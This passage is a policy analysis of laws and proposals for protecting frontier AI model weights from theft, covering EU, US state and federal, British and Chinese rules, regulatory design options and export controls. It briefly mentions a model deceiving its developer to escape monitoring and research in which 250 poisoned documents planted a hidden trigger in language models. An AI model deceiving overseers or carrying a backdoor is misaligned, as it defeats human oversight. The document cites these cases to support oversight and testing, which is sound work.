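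Each company that signs the Code sets its own security goal, naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code also lists security measures, including encryption, confidential computing, background checks, independent reviews and a register of every place where the company stores weights. A company may replace a measure with another that serves the same purpose.

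The Code sensibly mixes fixed controls with goals, but each company chooses its own goal, and the Code sets no minimum comparable to SL3. Anthropic signed the Code, but its ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the goal cover insiders. If the AI Office accepts that standard, a company could satisfy the Code without being able to stop its most skilled employees from stealing its models.

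A developer need not apply the security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and the duty also ends when the developer publishes the model's own weights. This makes sense for nonproliferation, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. But the protection could end quickly. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills, a model might qualify for the exemption little more than half a year after its release. It is less clear what should happen to a model that has fallen behind in hacking but is still ahead in biology.

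The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. A developer could argue that the Act does not cover a model it uses only for its own research, although the SL5 draft treats such models as the ones rival states would most want to steal.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that the AI Omnibus, a later EU law that postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change the August date.

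### American states mostly require publication

*California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a framework describing, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for those practices, so a company that accurately described weak security would meet this requirement.

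CSIS, using Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, counts three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, which Anthropic could easily have paid.

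SB 53 gives the published promises some legal force, because the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. But this also gives developers a reason to promise little. If a developer's framework limits access to the weights to 50 people, the developer can be sued for giving access to a 51st. A breach is much harder to prove when the framework promises only "appropriate access controls." A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

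No inspector checks whether a company does what its framework describes. The attorney general has to rely on the company's own documents and on staff who come forward. The law protects those staff from retaliation if their job involves managing these risks. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

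New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a federal proposal, finds that the act and Illinois's SB 315 both require developers to publish frameworks that cover the security of model weights. Both allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Illinois bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, would also require independent audits of large developers, which could check whether a company keeps its commitments, even if those are modest.

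California came closer than any other American state to setting a real security standard when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have required developers to protect their models against sophisticated attackers, including state-backed groups, before training began.

CSIS notes that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's security rules bind only developers, so a cloud company that hosts another company's model has no duty under these laws to guard the weights. The developer can require good security in its contract with the host, but if the host is careless, regulators can pursue only the developer. This gap is serious if the risk of theft depends largely on the holder with the weakest security.

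### When is a theft reportable?

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in January. The developer finds out on 1 March and can see that nobody has been hurt. Whether it must report the theft to the authorities depends on how each law defines an incident.

| Rule | When theft of weights counts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include exfiltration of weights | 5 days | In use |
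| California, SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only if actual harm occurs | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Only if actual harm occurs | 72 hours or 15 days (sources differ) | Passed by the legislature |
| Great American AI Act | Without proof of harm | 15 days | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Without proof of harm | 72 hours | Bill in Congress |

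The descriptions of New York, Illinois and the Great American AI Act are based on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. It lists 72 hours for Illinois, while CSIS lists 15 days.

In this example, the developer would have to report by 6 March under the EU's Code but would have nothing to report in California. If someone used the stolen model in September in an attack that injured people, California's 15-day deadline would start only when the developer discovered the connection, which it might never do. If an intelligence service used its copy quietly, the developer would never have to report under California law.

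The injury requirement looks odd beside the rest of SB 53. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even when nobody is hurt, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law's whistleblower section also uses a wider definition of an incident, which includes theft of weights that leads to loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't require the company to report anything.

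The bill that deals with theft most directly is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would require developers to report any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights. They would have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe this has happened, so they couldn't wait for an investigation to finish. An early report could help the government warn other holders that use the same vulnerable software.

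Such a broad definition may also produce many trivial reports. An employee who opened a weights file the day after her permission expired would have had unauthorised access, even if she copied nothing. But the definition would miss most of the known cases of theft and misuse at AI companies, because they didn't involve access to weights in the ordinary sense. Ding took documents, the contractors who used Claude Mythos without permission never reached its weights, and distillation copies a model's answers.

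A developer also can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. If a reporting law brought half of all state thefts to light instead of one in ten, hearing of none would lower the earlier illustrative estimate from 20% to about 11%, instead of 18%:

(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.11

The public would not see the reports in any case, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

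### What Executive Order 14409 leaves out

At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order sets a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it doesn't require developers to protect their models' weights. It calls for agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their hacking abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design biological weapons might not be covered.

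The order does call for cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements when the government gets access to a model, since the government may then be another holder. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from August, reports that the framework would keep models in high-security environments during the review, restrict employees' access and require detailed logs of who uses them. The framework applies only to closed models, not open-weight ones. These protections cover about a month of a model's life, and the White House encouraged companies to submit models close to release, so a developer might already have held the finished weights for months.

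The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The White House had not published the framework as of mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, says that officials showed the final version to selected companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so the companies relied largely on memory. The framework contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release, and companies still didn't know exactly which models it covered.

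Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that ten days after the order, the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center often opposes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point that companies have reason to fear refusing. Still, this pressure affects when a company may release a model and doesn't oblige it to guard the weights any better before then.

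A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Companies could get the kind of government help they would need to reach SL5, but the memorandum doesn't set a minimum level of security they must meet.

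The White House also obtained a voluntary accord from six companies on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA agreed to internal controls, checks by an internal team, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls it describes concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, not whether someone could steal the models. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

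### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act could go beyond a duty to publish and require large developers to meet a security standard. They would have to write, publish and follow a framework that covers security for "nonpublic model weights", much as they do in California. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage. The bill doesn't mention RAND's levels or name any class of attacker, so the strength of the standard would depend on that official.

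Every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would need a yearly independent audit of whether it had followed its framework. For companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the framework itself was good enough, and would report to the government at least every six months. Violating the rules on frameworks and incident reports would cost up to $1 million a day.

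Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released a broader discussion draft in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists three provisions on weights. Large developers would have to cover weight security in their published frameworks, a centre in the Commerce Department would write voluntary guidelines on AI security, and Congress's audit office would study whether existing protections for weights are sufficient. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most.

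A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after a serious incident is reported, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

As of December 2026, none of these proposals imposes any duty on developers. The FRONTIER Act went to committee when Obernolte introduced it. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress.

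The size of the fines matters as much as the wording. In the earlier example, the security upgrade would leave the developer $200 million a year worse off, so fines would change its decision only if not upgrading raised its expected fines by more than that. California's $1 million fine would make no difference. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine could reach $365 million for a violation that lasted a year, which would be enough if the developer had more than a 55% chance of having to pay it. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, so a chance of about one in three would be enough (treating euros and dollars as equal). In each case, the government would first have to prove that the missing upgrade broke the law, which is difficult when the company has written its own security goal.

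### Defence contracts

The US government can already impose security requirements on companies that want its business. In November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing in a certification scheme that checks contractors against NIST's SP 800-171. The standard protects information that a contractor handles for the department. It wouldn't normally protect the weights of a commercial model, though it might if the contractor had trained a version on defence data.

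Congress asked for something closer to a standard for AI in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026. The defence department must write physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, covering theft and insider threats, and include them in its contracts. It must prioritise the most capable systems, which are most likely to attract attackers. The requirements cover companies that store or host the AI as well as those that develop it, so they come closer than the state laws to binding every holder. But a developer could avoid them by not selling to the department, and they might apply only to the copies and systems used for defence work.

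### Britain and China

Britain's main document on AI security is the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the government published in January 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies face no fine for ignoring it. Its 13 principles include protecting models and other assets, securing infrastructure and controlling suppliers. It applies to AI systems in general and doesn't set a higher level of security for frontier models.

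British law is stricter for some cloud hosts. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, as they stood in 2025, required large cloud providers to manage risks to their systems, with fines of up to £17 million. Providers also had to report within 72 hours any incident that substantially affected their service. The reporting rule works well for breakdowns but poorly for theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them without disrupting the service. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rules to data centres and widen the range of incidents that companies must report.

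China has stricter general rules. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies to protect the networks they run according to a five-level scheme, based on how much harm a breach could do to the public and to national security. Systems at the third level and above need regular outside assessments, and the police supervise the scheme. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the largest fines for especially serious failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. Rules in force since November 2025 give most companies four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident, a much shorter deadline than any in the American proposals.

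These duties apply to a Chinese developer's computers whether or not they hold a frontier model, and the law doesn't single out weights for protection. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since 2023, deal mainly with content, training data and users' personal information. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) mentions the theft of a model's parameters as a risk, but it is guidance with no penalties. The Data Security Law adds stricter duties for data that officials classify as "important", which could in principle include the weights of a powerful model.

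## How could a government set and enforce a standard at home?

Once a government has set a security standard for frontier models, someone has to check whether companies meet it. Mitch and colleagues drew lessons from American security regimes in other fields. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the security profession, though few of them worked for an AI developer at the time.

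They conclude that a compliance regime needs four elements: an institution with legal authority, money and expert staff; clear requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and a means of enforcement, such as fines or the loss of a licence. When one element is weak, fewer companies comply.

### Nuclear plants and hospitals

Nobody can run an American nuclear plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can change, suspend or revoke it. Operators must report performance figures and any event that could compromise security. The NRC concentrates its inspections on plants where problems recur or could do the most harm, and it publishes violations and fines on its website.

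The rules for patient records under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, also look strict, and the worst violations can lead to prison. But more than a million organisations must follow these rules, and in the early years the health department mostly let them assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked even basic safeguards. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to only 60 people, while breaches and complaints rose. If 60 investigators each visited one organisation a week, they would need more than 300 years to visit a million.

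The Defense Department had a similar experience when it let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of them and found some that didn't even require a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

The number of organizations to regulate in frontier AI is much closer to that in nuclear power than in health care. If there were ten developers and twenty hosts and evaluators, a staff of 60 could assign two inspectors to each. But developers don't need a licence to train a model, so an AI regulator would start without licensing, the NRC's main leverage. The nuclear case is also better evidence that a regulator can control companies than that it can make them secure, because there is little public data on how well the plants would resist an attack.

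A regulator can also let its guidance go out of date or lose its legal powers. By 2020, the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants considered it irrelevant. In 2023 the legal authority for the department's chemical security programme expired, and the government could no longer enforce the rules. An AI regulator would need the power to revise its requirements without a new law, since methods of attack change much faster than Congress legislates.

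### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to govern AI security and rate each one. The ratings are their own judgements, based on the other industries.

| Option | Who runs it | Who has to comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Every developer above a risk threshold | High | High | High |
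| Authorisation for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for government | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and experts | Developers that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Under the last option, the government would help write standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give developers more access to its penetration tests and vetting programmes.

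The binding option is rated "high" for security, but it aims for roughly SL3 and SL4, so it wouldn't be expected to stop a leading state's top-priority operation.

Authorisation for federal use could start sooner because the White House can change purchasing rules without Congress. In the illustrative version, a model that handles secret data would need the equivalent of SL5. No developer is close to that, so agencies would have to stop using frontier models for secret work or, more likely, make exceptions. When the existing programme for cloud services was slow to approve suppliers, some agencies used unapproved ones.

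The history of the electricity grid shows the risk of relying on industry certification. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, power companies set up a body to oversee voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2003 the grid suffered its largest blackout, and in 2005 Congress made such standards enforceable. The industry could restore power after each blackout and then tighten the rules, but nobody can get stolen weights back. If a consortium of AI developers took decades to gain the power to enforce its standards, that would probably be too late.

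Industry bodies have expertise that a new regulator would lack, and companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped write them. A government could use that expertise and still enforce the standards itself. In the electricity sector, for example, the industry body now writes the standards, and the federal regulator approves them and makes them mandatory.

### One developer under binding rules

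Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the binding option, the developer registers the model through a secure website and reports the amount and source of the computing power it used. Because training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the regulator puts the developer in Tier 1, the strictest of three tiers.

The developer looks for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, and writes a security plan. The plan must include a fixed list of controls, which could roughly match SL3. It must also show how the developer will meet broader goals, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from copying or altering the weights. The developer chooses how to meet those goals, and the regulator decides whether the plan is good enough.

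Inspectors visit to check that the company follows the plan. They examine the buildings, interview security staff and executives, and watch employees carry out procedures. Between visits, the company reports serious incidents within 72 hours and sends quarterly figures, such as how long it takes to detect intruders.

Next, a team from the National Security Agency or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, attacks the company's systems. Suppose the team finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server. The inspectors missed this copy because the company's plan didn't mention it.

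The regulator issues a corrective order. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving the company 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one, with monthly calls to check progress. Thirty days may be reasonable for rebuilding a login system, but it is far too long to leave a copy of the weights exposed, since a thief could take it in an afternoon over a fast connection. The regulator should also be able to order the company to disconnect a machine the same day.

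If the company misses the deadline, its fine could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. At this company, the cap would be $400 million:

$10 million + 78 × $5 million = $400 million

The fine would therefore stop growing after 78 days. After 38 days it would reach $200 million, the amount that the developer in the earlier example saved each year by refusing a security upgrade. But the cap makes the fine much weaker for a smaller company. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the cap is $10 million, so the daily penalty adds nothing.

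The regulator could then publicise the violation and suspend the company's training or deployment of frontier models until the company fixed the problem. Suspension would put great commercial pressure on the company, but it wouldn't protect the copy on the test server. The regulator would deal with that danger more directly by ordering the company to delete unneeded copies or move the weights to an isolated machine.

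In this example, the developer would have paid nothing if it had fixed the server in time. Similarly, regulators in most of the regimes in the study seldom punish a company that corrects its mistakes. This encourages companies to cooperate, but it also lets a company neglect its security until someone notices. The regulator could discourage this neglect by fining companies that knowingly leave a weakness out of their plans, even if they fix it later.

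### What should put a model in the strictest tier?

Mitch and colleagues sort developers into tiers by training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and the developer can estimate it before training starts. Their illustrative cut-offs are 10²⁶ operations for Tier 1 and 10²³ for Tier 2.

Many start-ups could afford a run at the lower cut-off of 10²³ operations, which would cost about $140,000 if a run of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. Developers below that level also have to register their models and meet the baseline controls. If the baseline really matched SL3, which calls for at least 24 security staff, a start-up with ten employees would need more than twice as many security staff as it had employees. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the baseline for small developers to SL1 or SL2, or by exempting them.

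The upper cut-off would become less accurate over time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵, which would put the new model in Tier 2. The regulator could lower the cut-off, but the lower cut-off would also capture some less capable models.

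A model's capabilities in tests are a closer guide to its risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal oversight of AI developers, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI, and each higher level would require stronger safeguards. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

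Nobody can test a model until it at least partly exists, and by then the weights may already be worth stealing. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so developers would have to start before they have test results. A developer that tests its own model and benefits from a low rating has little reason to search hard for dangerous abilities, so the government or an independent tester would have to run the tests or check them.

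Spending is the earliest sign that a company may need strong security. A company that spends billions on AI is likely to need it whether or not it has trained a dangerous model yet, and auditors can check its accounts. The FRONTIER Act's audit rules use spending for this or a similar reason. But spending is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, since one company can spend heavily on serving customers while another may produce a dangerous model cheaply.

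A regulator could use these measures at different stages. A company with high spending would have to start preparing secure facilities. The regulator would assign each new model a provisional tier based on its planned training compute, then raise or lower the tier based on test results. It should also lower the tier once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, as the EU's Code already allows.

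### Hosts and evaluators

The binding option covers developers, so a careless cloud host could still undermine a careful developer's security. A government could address this by applying the standard to anyone who holds a frontier model. The American rules for chemical plants similarly applied to sites that held enough of certain dangerous chemicals, whether or not those sites had made them.

If AI rules worked similarly, a model's tier would apply to every holder of its weights. A developer couldn't send a Tier 1 model to a cloud host until the regulator had approved the host's security plan for that tier. The regulator could inspect and fine the host directly, without relying on the developer's contract. A large host would have to meet the standard only at sites that held such models.

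Small evaluators would find the cost harder to bear. Many could avoid it by testing the model on the developer's machines, because they would not hold a copy themselves. But the developer might then watch the tests and prepare for them. An evaluator that needed its own copy could keep it on one isolated machine, with a much simpler security plan than a cloud host's.

The government's own copies of model weights would be harder to inspect. Los Alamos holds the weights of OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, and Commerce Department inspectors might not be allowed access to it. Somebody with the right clearance would have to apply the same standard there, or the rules would exempt some of the copies that foreign spies would most like to steal.

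### Examiners who stay

Inspectors who visit once a year see a company for only a few days, and the company has had time to prepare. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would instead station federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models. While a company was still building a model, they would check whether its safeguards matched the danger and protected it from theft and misuse. The proposal compares the examiners to the federal officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. It limits their oversight to national security, not business decisions or content moderation.

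The main benefit is finding faults sooner. Suppose a serious fault appears at a random time and lasts until someone inspects the system. It would last six months on average with yearly inspections, but only about two weeks with monthly ones. In the earlier example, a thief who had compressed a model to a quarter of its size needed 46 days to send it over a slow link. Monthly inspections would give an examiner at least one chance to interrupt that theft, whereas a yearly inspection would probably miss it.

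Anthropic tried something similar without a legal requirement. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have, and it compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Most outsiders get much less access, and METR's earlier test of Anthropic's monitoring shows that outside evaluators can find real weaknesses. But METR mainly evaluates what models do. Its staff can't fine Anthropic or order it to fix anything, and Anthropic can presumably end their access because it granted it voluntarily.

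Congress is considering both government and independent examiners. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, while two rival bills would rely on independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before companies used or released them, which is different from checking whether anyone could steal the weights. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. The White House's AI task force is moving faster and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but a safety audit need not cover theft either.

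After a few years in the same office, resident examiners may come to see problems as the company does, or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies would reduce these risks, but it would also move them away from systems they know well.

An examiner with full access is also a potential insider threat. SL3 allows only 20 people to copy the weights, and adding examiners would weaken that limit. Examiners need to see logs, settings and access lists and to run tests, but they rarely need to be able to copy the model. Their reports would also interest spies, because a regulator that collected every developer's security plans would have a guide to the whole industry's weaknesses. Examiners could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive parts at the company's offices and leaving them there.

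### What would it cost small firms?

Start-ups have good reason to worry about security rules. Mitch and colleagues found that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the security rules for defence contractors as a serious barrier, and that some give up defence work as a result. If an AI standard deterred small developers in the same way, it would protect the largest ones from competition.

The usual answer is to exempt companies that aren't at the frontier. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, limit their security proposals to frontier systems for this reason. The exemption would cover most start-ups but rightly exclude a small company that had built a dangerous model, because a thief gets the same weights whether the developer has 50 employees or 5,000. Instead of exempting such a company, the government could help it pay for security or store its weights in a secure facility.

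Large companies complain more about overlapping rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, and that a federal law should override them. This is a fair objection to the rules on incident reports, because a single theft could trigger several deadlines under different definitions. It is less convincing for security requirements, because the state laws mostly make companies publish their practices and don't set a minimum. A federal standard would therefore add a duty that hardly exists yet. Congress could replace the separate reporting rules with one form and one deadline without overriding the rest of the state laws.

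### Would companies just complete a checklist?

Government rules could also lead companies to do the minimum, which is one reason to include penetration tests. Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies test the infrastructure while private machine-learning specialists try to poison the models. They want both because a model that is safe from theft can still contain a hidden flaw. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

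Employees are another check, since they know which procedures their colleagues ignore. The binding option would let them report violations to the regulator confidentially and would forbid retaliation. But a company that records everything its staff do, as the higher security levels encourage, may be able to work out who made a report, so the regulator would need a reporting channel outside the company's systems.

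### Vetting and civil liberties

Vetting affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company screens 1,000 employees, two of whom really are working for someone else. If the screening catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags about 52 employees:

0.80 × 2 + 0.05 × 998 ≈ 51.5

In this invented example, only about 3% of the staff flagged would be guilty, and the other 50 could lose their jobs or reputations. Any search for something rare has this problem. Foreign-born staff would probably suffer most, since investigators often treat family and friends abroad as a warning sign. At companies where many researchers are Chinese nationals, this could also drive away people the company needs.

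The simplest way to reduce the harm is to give fewer people access. If only 50 employees could reach the weights, the same screening would wrongly flag two or three of them. A company could move those people to other work while it investigated, and let them see the evidence and respond to it. Requiring a second person's approval also makes it less important to judge correctly who is trustworthy.

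Government investigators can use records that private employers can't, so official vetting of AI company staff would probably catch more spies. But it would also give officials some say over who may work at the leading companies, and they could misuse that power against critics or unpopular groups. If Congress allows official vetting, it should limit the vetting to people who can copy or alter model weights, and let anyone who fails appeal to somebody outside the agency that vetted them.

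### Secrecy as a shield

Companies could use security as an excuse to avoid outside scrutiny. A developer might cite the risk of theft when refusing to let academics study its model, or call an embarrassing incident too sensitive to publish. Governments can do the same. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House did so with its testing framework. Keeping rules secret prevents outsiders from judging whether they are adequate.

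Some secrecy is necessary, because a description of an unfixed flaw would help an attacker. But an attacker learns little from the general requirements, a model's tier or the date of its last inspection. Once a company has fixed a flaw, the regulator can usually publish the failure and how long the company took to fix it. The NRC publishes violations, and the health department publicly lists breaches that affected more than 500 people, so regulators of sensitive industries can disclose this much.

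The binding option is less transparent. Its yearly report on the industry would leave out company names, and the regulator could choose whether to name a company that broke the rules. Naming companies after a fixed delay would be better, because neither the company nor the regulator could hide a bad result. Customers and investors would then have a more reliable way to compare developers' security than the developers' own descriptions.

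## How can one state bind model holders abroad?

A regulator that can order a developer in California to delete a copy of a model has no such authority over a data centre in Abu Dhabi that holds the same weights. To control that copy, a government has to use its authority over its own companies, such as those that supply the model or the chips, or that have a contract with the host. The United States can do this more easily than most countries because American companies build many of the leading models and design most of the chips.

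The United States' main legal tool is export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system.

| Means | Whom it binds | What gives it force | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for exporting weights | Anyone sending a copy abroad | Criminal and civil penalties | No standing rule for weights |
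| Limits on foreign nationals at home | The developer, as an employer and perhaps as a seller of access | The same penalties | Used on two models in June 2026, then lifted |
| Conditions on chip sales | The foreign company that buys the chips | Loss of future chips | In use, with unpublished terms for the Gulf |
| Agreements with host governments | The host government | What that government would lose by breaking them | Agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
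| Cloud contracts | The host | Lawsuits and withdrawal of the model | Left to the companies |

A developer can write a cloud contract without waiting for any government. The contract can require inspections, limit which sites hold the weights, and let the developer withhold new models from a host that breaks the terms. But it doesn't bind the host's government. If a local intelligence service ordered the host to hand over a copy, the developer could sue the host afterwards but couldn't recover the weights.

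The main reason to want an agreement with the host government is that only it can promise that its police and spies will leave a data centre alone. No court could easily enforce that promise, so the government will keep it only if breaking it would mean losing something valuable. For a country building large data centres, the obvious candidate is its supply of American chips.

### The rule that would have controlled weights

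In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as the rule is formally titled, created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private. It would have been the first US export control on weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

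BIS reasoned that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, but could do a great deal of good "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions", so it didn't try to keep the weights in the United States. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and non-public weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule also set security requirements for storing advanced chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as a way to agree on security standards with companies and foreign governments while they were still building their data centres.

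The most direct way for a government to impose a security level on a foreign host is to require a licence before the model is exported, because the host can't get the model until the government is satisfied. The law-firm alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception that would have let a developer send model weights without a licence, subject to certain restrictions, to a foreign data centre owned by a company from an allied country. If the owner was from elsewhere, the developer would have had to apply for a licence, and Commerce could have refused or set conditions.

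The exception depended heavily on where a company had its headquarters, which roughly indicates its loyalties but is a poor measure of its security. The rule also covered only closed weights, so a developer that needed a licence to send a copy to one foreign company could have published the same weights worldwide without one. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, open models were exempt because nobody can contain weights after publication. That is a good reason not to control copies that are already public, but a weak reason to exempt the decision to publish.

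Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement officials to ignore it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

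The complaint about second-tier countries was mainly about chips, and the announcement did not explain what was wrong with controlling weights. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to formally repeal the 2025 rule, through a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule deleted the export category for model weights but kept some other parts of the 2025 rule, including the worldwide reach of controls on certain foreign-made chips. BIS therefore chose to drop the control on weights when it could have kept it.

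### Chips as leverage

A foreign data centre that wants the best American chips may accept conditions that American law could not otherwise impose on it. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals followed American partnership agreements on AI with both governments and were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

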